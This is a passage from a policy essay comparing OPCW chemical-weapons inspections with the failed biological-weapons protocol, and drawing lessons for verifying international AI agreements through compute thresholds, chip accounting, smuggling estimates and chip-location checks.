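| Other plants | Formaldehyde and most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

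Three unusually toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds. Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine have a special rule because nerve agents contain phosphorus, usually with sulphur or fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. A plant that already handles these elements is closer to being able to make a weapon. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine and defence against chemical attack, but no more than one tonne in total.

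Each member state must set up a national authority, which collects this information from companies, files the declarations with the OPCW and escorts the inspectors. Britain's authority, a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires companies and universities to supply the information and admit the inspectors. In 2025 the authority declared nine Schedule 2 sites, one Schedule 1 site and 66 other plants.

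In November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive laws to carry out the treaty and 62 had only partial laws or none, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Declarations are also often late. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 72 states that met the deadline of 31 March 2026. For the previous year, 76 had filed on time, and the total reached 101 after another twelve months. A state with no law cannot make companies report what they produce, so an inspector in The Hague cannot easily tell whether a blank declaration means that the state has no industry to report or that it lacks the information.

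### One plant through a routine inspection

A company might make 60 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sell it to makers of ink and dye. Every autumn it would tell its national authority how much it expects to make in the coming year, and every spring it would report how much it made and broadly what for. The authority would pass the figures to The Hague.

OPCW staff choose which Schedule 2 sites to inspect by judging the risk each one poses, given its chemicals, equipment and earlier inspection results. For Schedule 3 sites and other plants, a computer picks sites at random, weighted by geography and what the OPCW knows about each site. If a site that falls under more than one category has been inspected under one of them, it counts as already visited in the draw, which makes another visit less likely.

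The government gets at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches a Schedule 2 site, and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or another plant. The biological protocol would have given hosts 14 days. When the inspectors enter the country, officials check their equipment against an approved list, and some enforce it strictly. Smithson describes an early inspection in the United States where the team had brought the wrong plug adapter. Their hosts refused to lend them one or let them buy one at a nearby shop, because nobody had approved it as inspection equipment.

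At the plant, managers have up to three hours to explain the layout, the safety rules and the production process. The team then proposes a plan and can stay for up to 96 hours, compared with 24 at a Schedule 3 site or another plant. It has to establish that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches the declaration, and that no thiodiglycol has gone to a prohibited use. Diversion is a question of purpose, and the inspectors approach it with arithmetic:

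unexplained quantity = opening stock + production − sales − use on site − closing stock

If the plant began the year with 5 tonnes, made 60 and sold 52, it should have 13 in its tanks. If the tanks hold only 3 tonnes, the managers have to explain where the other 10 went. The inspectors check sales against invoices and shipping papers, and production against purchases of raw materials, so a manager who falsifies one set of records has to falsify the others to match.

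Chemicals are much harder to track once they leave the factory. Exporting and importing governments both report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) found that their figures for the previous year disagreed for 567 of the 807 transfers large enough to declare. Most of the discrepancies probably have innocent causes, such as different customs codes or a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. But with so many discrepancies, a diverted shipment might go unnoticed.

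After reviewing the records, the inspectors walk the production line from the raw materials store to the loading bay. They look for anything that does not fit the declared product, such as pipes that lead to an extra reactor. Making nerve agents requires corrosion-resistant vessels and, at the final stage, special containment and ventilation. But Tucker warns in *Verification Provisions of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that some countries may cut corners on worker safety.

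The team may also ask for a sample, which the plant's own staff usually take while the inspectors watch. A portable instrument separates the mixture into its components, breaks up their molecules and compares the masses of the fragments with a library of known chemicals. The inspectors can set the software to report only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn whether mustard gas is present without learning what else is in the company's recipe. Inspections seldom include sampling. Only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 did, down from 11 of 241 in 2015, and none did in 2021 or 2022.

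The inspection team gives its preliminary findings to the host government within 24 hours of finishing, and the government can comment on the report before it goes to the director-general. In 2024 none of the 200 inspections ended in what the OPCW calls an "uncertainty". Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, 108 led the inspectors to ask for more information in future declarations, and at three sites the team found that the plant should not have been on the list. The inspectors were therefore mostly correcting paperwork. An accurate list of what legitimate plants do makes an unusual one easier to notice, but these results are also what we would expect if violators avoided declared sites.

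The treaty requires the OPCW to use the least intrusive inspection methods that will do the job, and its confidentiality annex governs how the data are handled. States decide how secret their own information is, and staff may share it only with those who need it. One government has classified its own name as highly protected, so the OPCW's report names seven of the eight states that declared chemical weapons and calls the other "a State Party". The yearbook chapter by Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, lists South Korea among the possessors.

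This evidence shows that the thiodiglycol is where an ink supplier would have sent it, and that the plant lacks the equipment for the next step towards mustard gas. Both findings are much more likely at a legitimate plant than at one that feeds a weapons programme, though inspectors still can't tell from them what the owner intends.

### How much the inspectors see

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the number of inspectors doing this work at about 100. The OPCW caps their service at seven years, so it regularly loses experienced inspectors. At the end of 2024 the treaty's members had 5,502 declarable industrial sites, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. The average waits below assume that inspections continue at the 2024 rate.

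| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average wait between visits | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |

The OPCW conducted 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, and about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. It planned 200 for 2025 and 210 for 2026. The budget provides for a return to 241 in 2027, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*. Inspectors had completed 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today*. Adding the yearly figures since then gives a total of a little under 5,000 by the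 end of 2025, if the OPCW finished that year's programme.

The number of inspections has also fallen for lack of money. Zanders and colleagues record that a budget shortfall forced the OPCW to cut inspections in 2001. In October 2025 the OPCW had to spend its entire reserve fund because member states, including some of the largest contributors, were late with their payments.

An ordinary chemical plant therefore has about a 15 percent chance of at least one visit in five years. Pearson and colleagues' figures for the biological protocol implied about 17 percent, so the frequency of visits to ordinary plants cannot explain why the chemical system is thought to work. That system's advantage is at the few hundred sites on Schedules 1 and 2, where inspectors come every few years and stay for days.

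Governments have also restricted what inspectors may do. The US Congress passed its law on the treaty only in October 1998, and Smithson complained that the law's exemptions weakened the treaty. The law forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The OPCW can normally send a sample to two independent laboratories in different countries. The ban on exporting samples matters most in a dispute, because a rival might not trust an American laboratory to test a sample from an American plant. At military depots, US officials also refused to let inspectors weigh containers of chemical agent and limited how many shells inspectors could tag in each store for later checks.

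In mid-1999, more than two years after the treaty took effect, the US had still not declared its commercial plants. Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until it did.

Another gap is that new agents may not be on the treaty's schedules. The Novichoks were on none when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The treaty's members added them in November 2019, in the first amendment to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020, decades after Soviet chemists had developed the agents. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that laboratories have been able to synthesise since the 1990s.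 It is not on any schedule, although the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

The director-general replied to the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The ban therefore covers epibatidine, but states do not have to declare it and routine inspections would not look for it. Even a scheduled agent would probably go undetected if somebody made only enough to murder one person, because the system's thresholds are set for the quantities an army would need.

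Whether tear gas is legal depends on what it is used for. Police may use it against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they held such agents. They need not accept regular inspections of their stocks, and the OPCW's director-general told members in 2025 that his staff cannot verify that governments use the agents only for policing. On three occasions, OPCW laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, evidence that inspecting stocks could not have provided.

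### Why one treaty got inspectors and the other did not

When the chemical treaty began, its members still had weapons to destroy. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and 14 states declared 97 factories that had made them. Monitoring the destruction gave the new organisation staff, a budget and visible results within months. By mid-June 1999 it had carried out more than 500 inspections, only 120 of them at commercial plants. The biological convention had required its members to destroy or convert their stocks within nine months of March 1975, so a member that declared a stockpile in the 1990s would have been admitting a breach. The chemical stockpiles help to explain why governments paid for an inspectorate, but not why they let it into private factories.

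The materials help explain why chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones. According to Tucker, a state that wants chemical weapons has to import or make chemicals from a fairly short list, and the amount of agent it can produce is proportional to the amount of ingredients it obtains, so inspectors can track the ingredients. Nerve agents and mustard gas also leave distinctive residues that tend to last for weeks and sometimes years, and it is difficult to clean every trace from a nerve agent plant. A biological programme can grow its agent in ordinary nutrients from a small seed culture, which a state can get from a sick animal, so inspectors have no equivalent of thiodiglycol, a mustard gas ingredient, to count. Some chemical weapons are also hard to track. Armies used chlorine in the First World War, for example, and industry uses far too much of it for anyone to trace.

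The quantities needed make this difference much larger. Tucker puts a militarily significant stock at between 80 and 1,000 tonnes for chemical agents, and between a few kilograms and some tens of kilograms for biological ones. A threshold of one tonne or 30 tonnes therefore catches most plants that could supply an army with chemical weapons. Zanders and colleagues note that quantity thresholds are of limited value in biology because a small culture grows so quickly. Tucker thought a full chemical arsenal needed a fairly large industrial site, whereas a biological one might fit into a small warehouse. These estimates concern wars between states. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, built up a chemical arsenal undetected and attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, so even a small chemical programme can stay hidden.

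Industry wanted the chemical treaty but mostly feared the biological one, partly for commercial reasons. Most chemical products are not very secret, and firms worry mainly about protecting unpatented manufacturing methods, whereas a biotechnology company's future may depend on one engineered microbe. Chemical firms also stood to lose sales if their government stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members, and American firms lobbied the Senate to approve it. Chemical firms had also helped write the rules, which may be why most of them can expect only a one-day inspection about once every thirty years.

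Military secrecy was a problem in both the chemical and the biological weapons talks. American officials were wary of foreign inspectors on their bases, and would not lend one a plug adapter. But their government had already decided to destroy the chemical weapons they were protecting, and secrets about obsolete shells would lose their value once the shells were gone. Biodefence, by contrast, was growing in 2001, and the US did not want to reveal which diseases it could not yet stop. Inspections have proved possible even at government laboratories for defence against chemical attack. An OPCW team visited Britain's, at Porton Down, in 2025.

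Chemistry hardly changed between 1984, when Bush presented his draft, and 1992, when the negotiators finished, so the technical differences between chemical and biological weapons cannot explain why the chemical treaty arrived when it did. By 1992 the politics had changed. The superpowers had stopped competing, Iraq had reminded everyone what the weapons do, and no government had yet grown disillusioned with the new order. The biological talks only started in 1995. By the time negotiators had a complete text, the US administration in office disliked such treaties, and Russia and Iran had their own reasons to hold out.

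Leadership mattered for similar reasons. Thakur considers American leadership crucial to the chemical treaty, which Bush backed both as vice-president and as president. Even so, the Senate approved it only five days before it took effect in April 1997. Nobody with comparable power took up the biological protocol. Britain and South Africa did much of the drafting, but neither could offer concessions for the United States.

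Technical factors made inspections worth having in chemistry, and political factors got them adopted. Biology had neither advantage in 2001. A friendlier American government might have secured the protocol, but inspectors under it would still have had a much harder job than the OPCW's, because biological weapons had no short list of ingredients to track. It is less clear whether the chemical treaty would have survived a ten-year delay. A sceptical government in 2001 could have correctly objected that most plants would almost never be inspected.

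In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a simpler explanation based on two features of a dual-use technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. If they look alike, inspectors have to examine more to detect a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry and the rest of the military. The deeper the integration, the more unrelated secrets inspectors will see. Agreement is hardest when the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is deeply integrated, because any inspection thorough enough to detect a violation also reveals too many of those secrets.

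This theory fits the biological protocol well, including Mahley's complaint that its visits were both too weak and too intrusive. It fits the chemical case less neatly. Chemical weapons are easy to recognise once made, but their ingredients are part of one of the world's largest civilian industries. Under the theory, such deep integration should have made companies resist. Instead, they became a powerful lobby for the treaty, because they had so much legitimate trade and a lot to lose from being associated with poison gas.

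Distinguishability depends partly on the technology, but negotiators also increased it by choosing which chemicals to list, setting thresholds, requiring two governments to report each shipment and building a library of chemical signatures. Inspectors can learn little from a tonne of thiodiglycol alone, but a good deal from finding that a tonne is missing from a declared account. The two variables also stay much the same from year to year, so they cannot explain why agreement came suddenly in 1992 or how much one president's support mattered. They are better at predicting the cost of an inspection than whether governments will accept that cost.

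AI resembles biology in some ways and chemistry in others. Its chips are as dual-use as a fermenter, but training a leading model takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Until the model is trained and can be copied, AI is in that respect closer to chemistry, where a verifier can start by counting a scarce ingredient.

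## Turning a purpose into claims that can be checked

Before anyone counts AI chips, the parties have to agree on what the count should prove. Both weapons treaties ban purposes, and their members have argued for decades about how to connect those bans to things an inspector can measure.

### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the BWC commits members never to make or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful ends. Article II of the CWC treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in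 ways that do not depend on their toxicity, for instance as rocket fuel.

A state cannot escape a ban worded like this by inventing a new poison. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* describes the CWC's definition as broad enough to cover "known, unknown and future toxic chemicals". The wording also permits ordinary industrial uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, and Arms Control Law's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when somebody releases it to injure or kill. An instrument can identify and weigh the gas in a cylinder, but it cannot detect what the owner intends to do with it.

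Both treaties mention types and quantities, which an inspector can compare with the stated purpose. Doctors use botulinum toxin in minute doses, so a state with a kilogram of it could not plausibly claim it was for patients. The criterion is hardest to apply when the quantity suits a permitted purpose.

A ban that exempts permitted purposes is also only as strict as its definitions of those purposes. In *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* (1994), the Harvard Sussex Program pointed out that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "law enforcement" without defining it. States must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but they need not name those they hold for other police work. A government could therefore develop a disabling chemical for military use and call it a police weapon, provided that it was not on Schedule 1. The editorial attributed the vague wording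 to negotiators rushing to meet a deadline in August 1992. Some governments had wanted room for new disabling agents, and one wanted to go on executing prisoners with toxic chemicals. An AI agreement that permitted "defensive cybersecurity" or "safety research" without defining them would have the same weakness.

### What the lists and thresholds are for

Inspectors use the CWC's schedules to decide where to look, but the schedules don't limit what the treaty bans. Article II also exempts some plants from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, using criteria an inspector can check without knowing what anyone intends. One exemption covers plants that could make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals a year, where capacity normally means what the plant has achieved in test runs. Another covers a declared and inspected plant where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product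 and makes up no more than 3 percent of the output.

In the biological talks, some governments wanted to use numbers differently. Russia proposed quantities that would have defined compliance itself. The meeting records kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also include a 1997 Ukrainian paper on threshold quantities. One disputed phrase in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's drafts defined a biological weapon as one "specifically designed to cause disease". Taken alone, that definition might have let a state keep a freezer full of anthrax bacteria and argue that it had not yet designed a weapon.

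In a 2024 article also called *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, Littlewood and Lentzos write that Russia has revived its proposals for definitions, lists of pathogens and equipment, and material accounting. Most Western governments reject a test based on quantities, because the ban depends on what something is for. Russia has a point, because an accused state needs to know what evidence would clear it. But the two sides disagree less about using numbers than about their legal effect. Western governments accepted the size criteria that Tóth's draft protocol used to decide which plants had to be declared. A threshold can support a ban based on purpose if it only triggers a declaration, but it replaces the ban if it defines compliance.

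Proposed AI agreements use computation thresholds both to trigger audits and to ban training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would require audits of any training above a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their stricter proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone.

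### Six claims about AI

The claims below run roughly from the least demanding to the most. A verifier can check the number of chips without learning any of the owner's software secrets, but would have to read users' requests to check the claim about targeting and cyberattack.

| Claim | What a verifier could observe | What stays unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| This site holds N chips | The chips, their serial numbers and the power supply | What the chips compute, and any chips elsewhere |
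| No training run above a set FLOP count took place | Chip-hours used, and a record of each job | Runs on undeclared chips, and what the smaller models can do |
| These chips only run inference | Data traffic, power use and software | What the outputs are for |
| The model served is the one that was evaluated | A digital fingerprint of the weights | Whether the tests looked for the right dangers |
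| The model was trained on this data | The data, the training log and the result of repeating part of the run | What else the model can do with what it learned |
| The model is not used for targeting or cyberattack | Requests, answers and the use of tools, if the owner reveals them | What people do with the answers, and copies running elsewhere |

A cheat could comply with the letter of each claim. If the claim is a chip count, the owner can report one building accurately and put more chips in another, or replace the old chips with faster ones. Scher and colleagues address replacement by counting in "H100-equivalents", a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

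A developer can evade a limit on the size of training runs by splitting them. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it could split a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP into seven, each starting from the weights saved by the last. The rule could prevent this by counting all the computation that went into a model's weights. The developer might then use a large existing model to write training text for a new one, which would gain some of the larger model's ability while adding little to its own FLOP count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could also carry out one large run together.

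A claim that chips only run inference can be true even if the chips are doing what a rival fears. They could be running thousands of copies of a coding model that designs the next model, or generating examples that another cluster uses to train it.

A company could show that it serves the same model that testers evaluated by publishing a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight does. But the same weights can behave differently if the company gives the model hacking tools, or more time to work on a problem than the testers allowed. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for a fuller record in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, writing that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. These records would reveal a change of tools, but they wouldn't show whether the tests were poorly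 chosen.

Even genuine training data can mislead inspectors about what a model is for. Ordinary computer code teaches a model to write software, which also helps it find flaws in other people's software. The developer could also train a model on the declared data, keep that version for inspectors, and train a copy further.

The claim about targeting and cyberattack is the most valuable to a rival and the easiest to evade. A request to find flaws in a web server may come from the server's owner or from an attacker, and an attacker can split the job into several innocent-looking questions. An army could use a model to rank buildings by military importance, call it a planning aid, and say that only its officers do the targeting.

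### From a goal to a claim

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the task into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. One of their examples is a rule that developers must test powerful models for how much they would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before wide release. To check compliance, a verifier would need to establish four things:

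- The declared models and their outputs came from the declared process.
- The test results are genuine.
- Declared work accounts for the use of all known data centres.
- Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could break the rule.

A company could help with the first two of these for its own models, but a rival state also needs the other two. The rival learns little from being told that "this model passed" if there may be another model it has never heard of.

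The RAND approach is useful because much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule. Once a verifier knows which models, data and code were used, it can run whatever tests the parties have agreed. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly argues that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development, steer it or stop it. But Baker and colleagues study only computations that use thousands of chips for months, and they warn that proving compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule serves its purpose. For example, a state might prove beyond doubt that it used fewer operations than the rule allows and still have built a dangerous model.

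*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assesses how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. They think that rules on computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort. Agreements to share chips are already verifiable, but only if the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse them. So verification gets harder as the claim moves from the hardware towards its use.

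Researchers may therefore be tempted to choose whatever is easiest to check. Scher and Thiergart write that an ideal agreement might require an approved argument that each powerful model is safe, but the science is too immature, so they use the size of the training run as a stand-in. Amodo, which is building verification tools, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that some of its tools work for only one claim, and it wants companies and governments to say which claims matter most.

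The US-China study by Shih and colleagues presents its three groups of methods (oversight, proof and infrastructure) as complementary, so the two governments could use different methods for different claims. They would still have to agree on the claims, and neither is likely to accept a wording that only the other can check.

One wording almost entirely avoids the question of purpose. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, discusses an agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and ban large runs that were undeclared or unmonitored. A secret run would be a breach even if it was for cancer research. The article assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises and that neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If either does expect that, it has a strong reason to hide a run, and the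 agreement then depends on finding undeclared chips.

### A cluster for medical research

Suppose a government declares that a cluster of 2,000 chips "serves medical research only". No single measurement could confirm this, but a verifier can break the claim into parts.

| Words | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| "This cluster" | 2,000 chips with known serial numbers, in one building, with no fast connection to chips elsewhere |
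| "serves" | Only staff of twelve named hospitals and universities can submit jobs |
| "medical research" | The chips run only registered models on registered data, such as scans and protein structures |
| "only" | Declared jobs explain nearly all the computing capacity |

A claim that chips run "only" declared jobs needs a numerical tolerance, because no log will match the hardware perfectly. In a 30-day month, 2,000 chips provide 1.44 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for 1.38 million, 60,000 are missing, or about 4 percent. The chips may have been idle or broken during those hours, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, they could also have supplied almost 9 × 10²² FLOP, well above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Over twelve such months, the total would be just over 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a run that Scher and colleagues would ban. The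 parties have to agree on how large a gap is acceptable and over how long a period the verifier adds the gaps together.

The verifier can also borrow the CWC's test of whether quantities suit the declared purpose. For example, a few small hospitals that keep 2,000 chips busy all year but hardly ever publish anything would need to explain what they use the chips for.

If all these checks succeed, they are strong evidence that nobody is secretly training a large general-purpose model, but much weaker evidence against a weapons programme that does the same work as a medical one. A drug company can use a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous to discard them, and a weapons designer could use the same model to choose them. Both could also use the same data and staff, and their records might look identical. Someone could also copy the finished weights to a portable drive and use them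 elsewhere.

Even the word "medical" can be unclear. An army doctor who tests antidotes to nerve agents is doing medical research, and the CWC permits protective work of this kind, but a rival may want to know which agents the army expects to face. The government could offer a narrower claim, that named users ran registered models on registered data and that less than 1 percent of the capacity is unexplained. A verifier might be able to confirm that, but the rival would then have to decide whether it was enough, since the narrower claim doesn't cover what the research is for.

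### Better methods and FLOP limits

A FLOP limit is attractive because large training runs need many expensive chips. On the assumptions above, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three days. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and these would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴.

But FLOP measure the effort that went into a model, and what a given effort buys keeps growing. Researchers find better training methods and better data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less computation. If *h* is the number of months in which such progress halves the computation needed, then:

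equivalent FLOP at the old level of efficiency = actual FLOP × 2^(months passed ÷ *h*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is eight months. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their limit. After sixteen months of progress at that rate, a developer could match the model with a training run within the limit. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Scher and Thiergart concede that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and inference.

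The usual reply is that the parties can lower the limit, but the chemical treaty suggests that this could be slow. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the Salisbury attack prompted the treaty's members to add the Novichoks to its schedules. The change took effect 27 months after the attack. At the illustrative rate, methods would improve about tenfold in that time, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit what had once needed 10²⁵. Two governments could certainly act faster than the treaty's 190 members, which is why Scher and colleagues would leave the decision to a small council that starts with only the United States and China. But the government that was ahead in methods would have little reason to lower the limit quickly.

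Each reduction in the limit also makes the verifier's job harder. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheat willing to wait three months needs about 320 chips. At 10²³ they need 32, and at 10²² only three or four, which fit in a single server. Faster chips would lower these numbers further. As the limit falls, verifying AI therefore becomes less like verifying chemical weapons and more like verifying biological weapons, where a useful programme may fit in one room.

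For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. If governments could enforce that, a FLOP limit would stay effective much longer. But many useful ideas begin on a whiteboard or in a small experiment, and the same idea may reduce the compute needed to train a banned model and to run a permitted one, so the verifier would have to judge what the research was for.

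## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

An agreement to limit AI training would cover every chip a state controls, but inspectors can visit only the chips they know about. A government that cheated would probably do so at a site it had not declared. Finding no violations at the declared sites is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because inspectors would be almost as likely to find none if the state were cheating as if it were honest.

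Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a rival puts the chance of cheating at 10 percent and expects a cheat to use an undeclared site nine times out of ten. If inspectors examine every declared site perfectly and find nothing wrong, the chance of cheating falls only to about 9 percent. If the rival can also find four out of five undeclared sites, and its search finds none, the chance falls to about 2 percent, so most of the reassurance comes from the search.

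Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips and less into looking for secret buildings. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, but AI chips come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor.

### Building the list

A verifier would start from a baseline declaration. On an agreed date, each state would list its data centres above a certain size, with the model and serial number of every AI chip in them. It would also have to list chips not yet installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. Stored chips use no power and need no cooling, so a search for data centres would miss them.

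The verifier would then compare the declaration with the records of manufacturers and customs offices:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − scrapped − declared

Chemical inspectors do a similar calculation for thiodiglycol, and in both cases the difficulty is getting honest figures. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, cites a press investigation of Megaspeed. This Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia's check of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 unexplained, though Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them reached China.

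Customs data offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries both record each shipment. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's figures for a separate smuggling case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips. The gap does not prove smuggling, since the OPCW finds mismatches in most of the chemical transfers it compares, but late paperwork can hardly explain one this large.

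Smugglers can defeat customs checks by lying about their cargo. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At about $30,000 per chip, that is about 400 chips. Manufacturers' records are limited too, because they often end with an early buyer. When a server containing banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its maker said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*, 2026).

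Counting chips on site is the most reliable part of the process, and inspectors do not need to read every serial number. If a site declares 10,000 chips and 500 are missing, a random sample of 90 serial numbers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If only 100 are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 450 for the same chance. But the count will not reveal extra chips in a room the owner keeps closed, and an owner could borrow chips from another site for the day. Inspectors would therefore have to arrive at short notice, visit several sites at once or leave cameras behind. They would also need evidence that the chip under each label was genuine.

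### How many chips have gone astray

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its experience is the best available test of how well anyone can track the chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing capacity. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

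Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false reports and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips inside China and how much each sold. The first method gave a middle estimate of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected; Epoch AI considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

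An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, had earlier arrived at 452,000. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates drew on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of all the computing capacity available to China, including rented Western machines. One analyst got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips. Another, who admitted to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing", got 2.8 million by estimating the demand for chips.

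The width of Epoch AI's range matters more to a verifier than its middle. The low and high figures differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 secret clusters of 10,000 chips each. The Chinese government could probably produce a narrower estimate, since selling these chips is legal in China and the vendors advertise. But Washington would learn from an honest baseline declaration which companies had bought smuggled chips, so Beijing might refuse to make one without a promise that the buyers would go unpunished.

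### Chips that report where they are

Checking each chip's location remotely would save inspectors a lot of travel. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues had assessed whether five kinds of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and "ping" timing met all four criteria. Video inspections, satellite positioning and companies' inventory software fell short on security.

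In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, which Scher and Thiergart identify as the main weak point. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a small device in Singapore and answer from there while the chip worked in Shanghai.

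Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still considers inspections a useful supplement, because when a chip stops responding to pings, investigators have a lead but don't know where the chip is.

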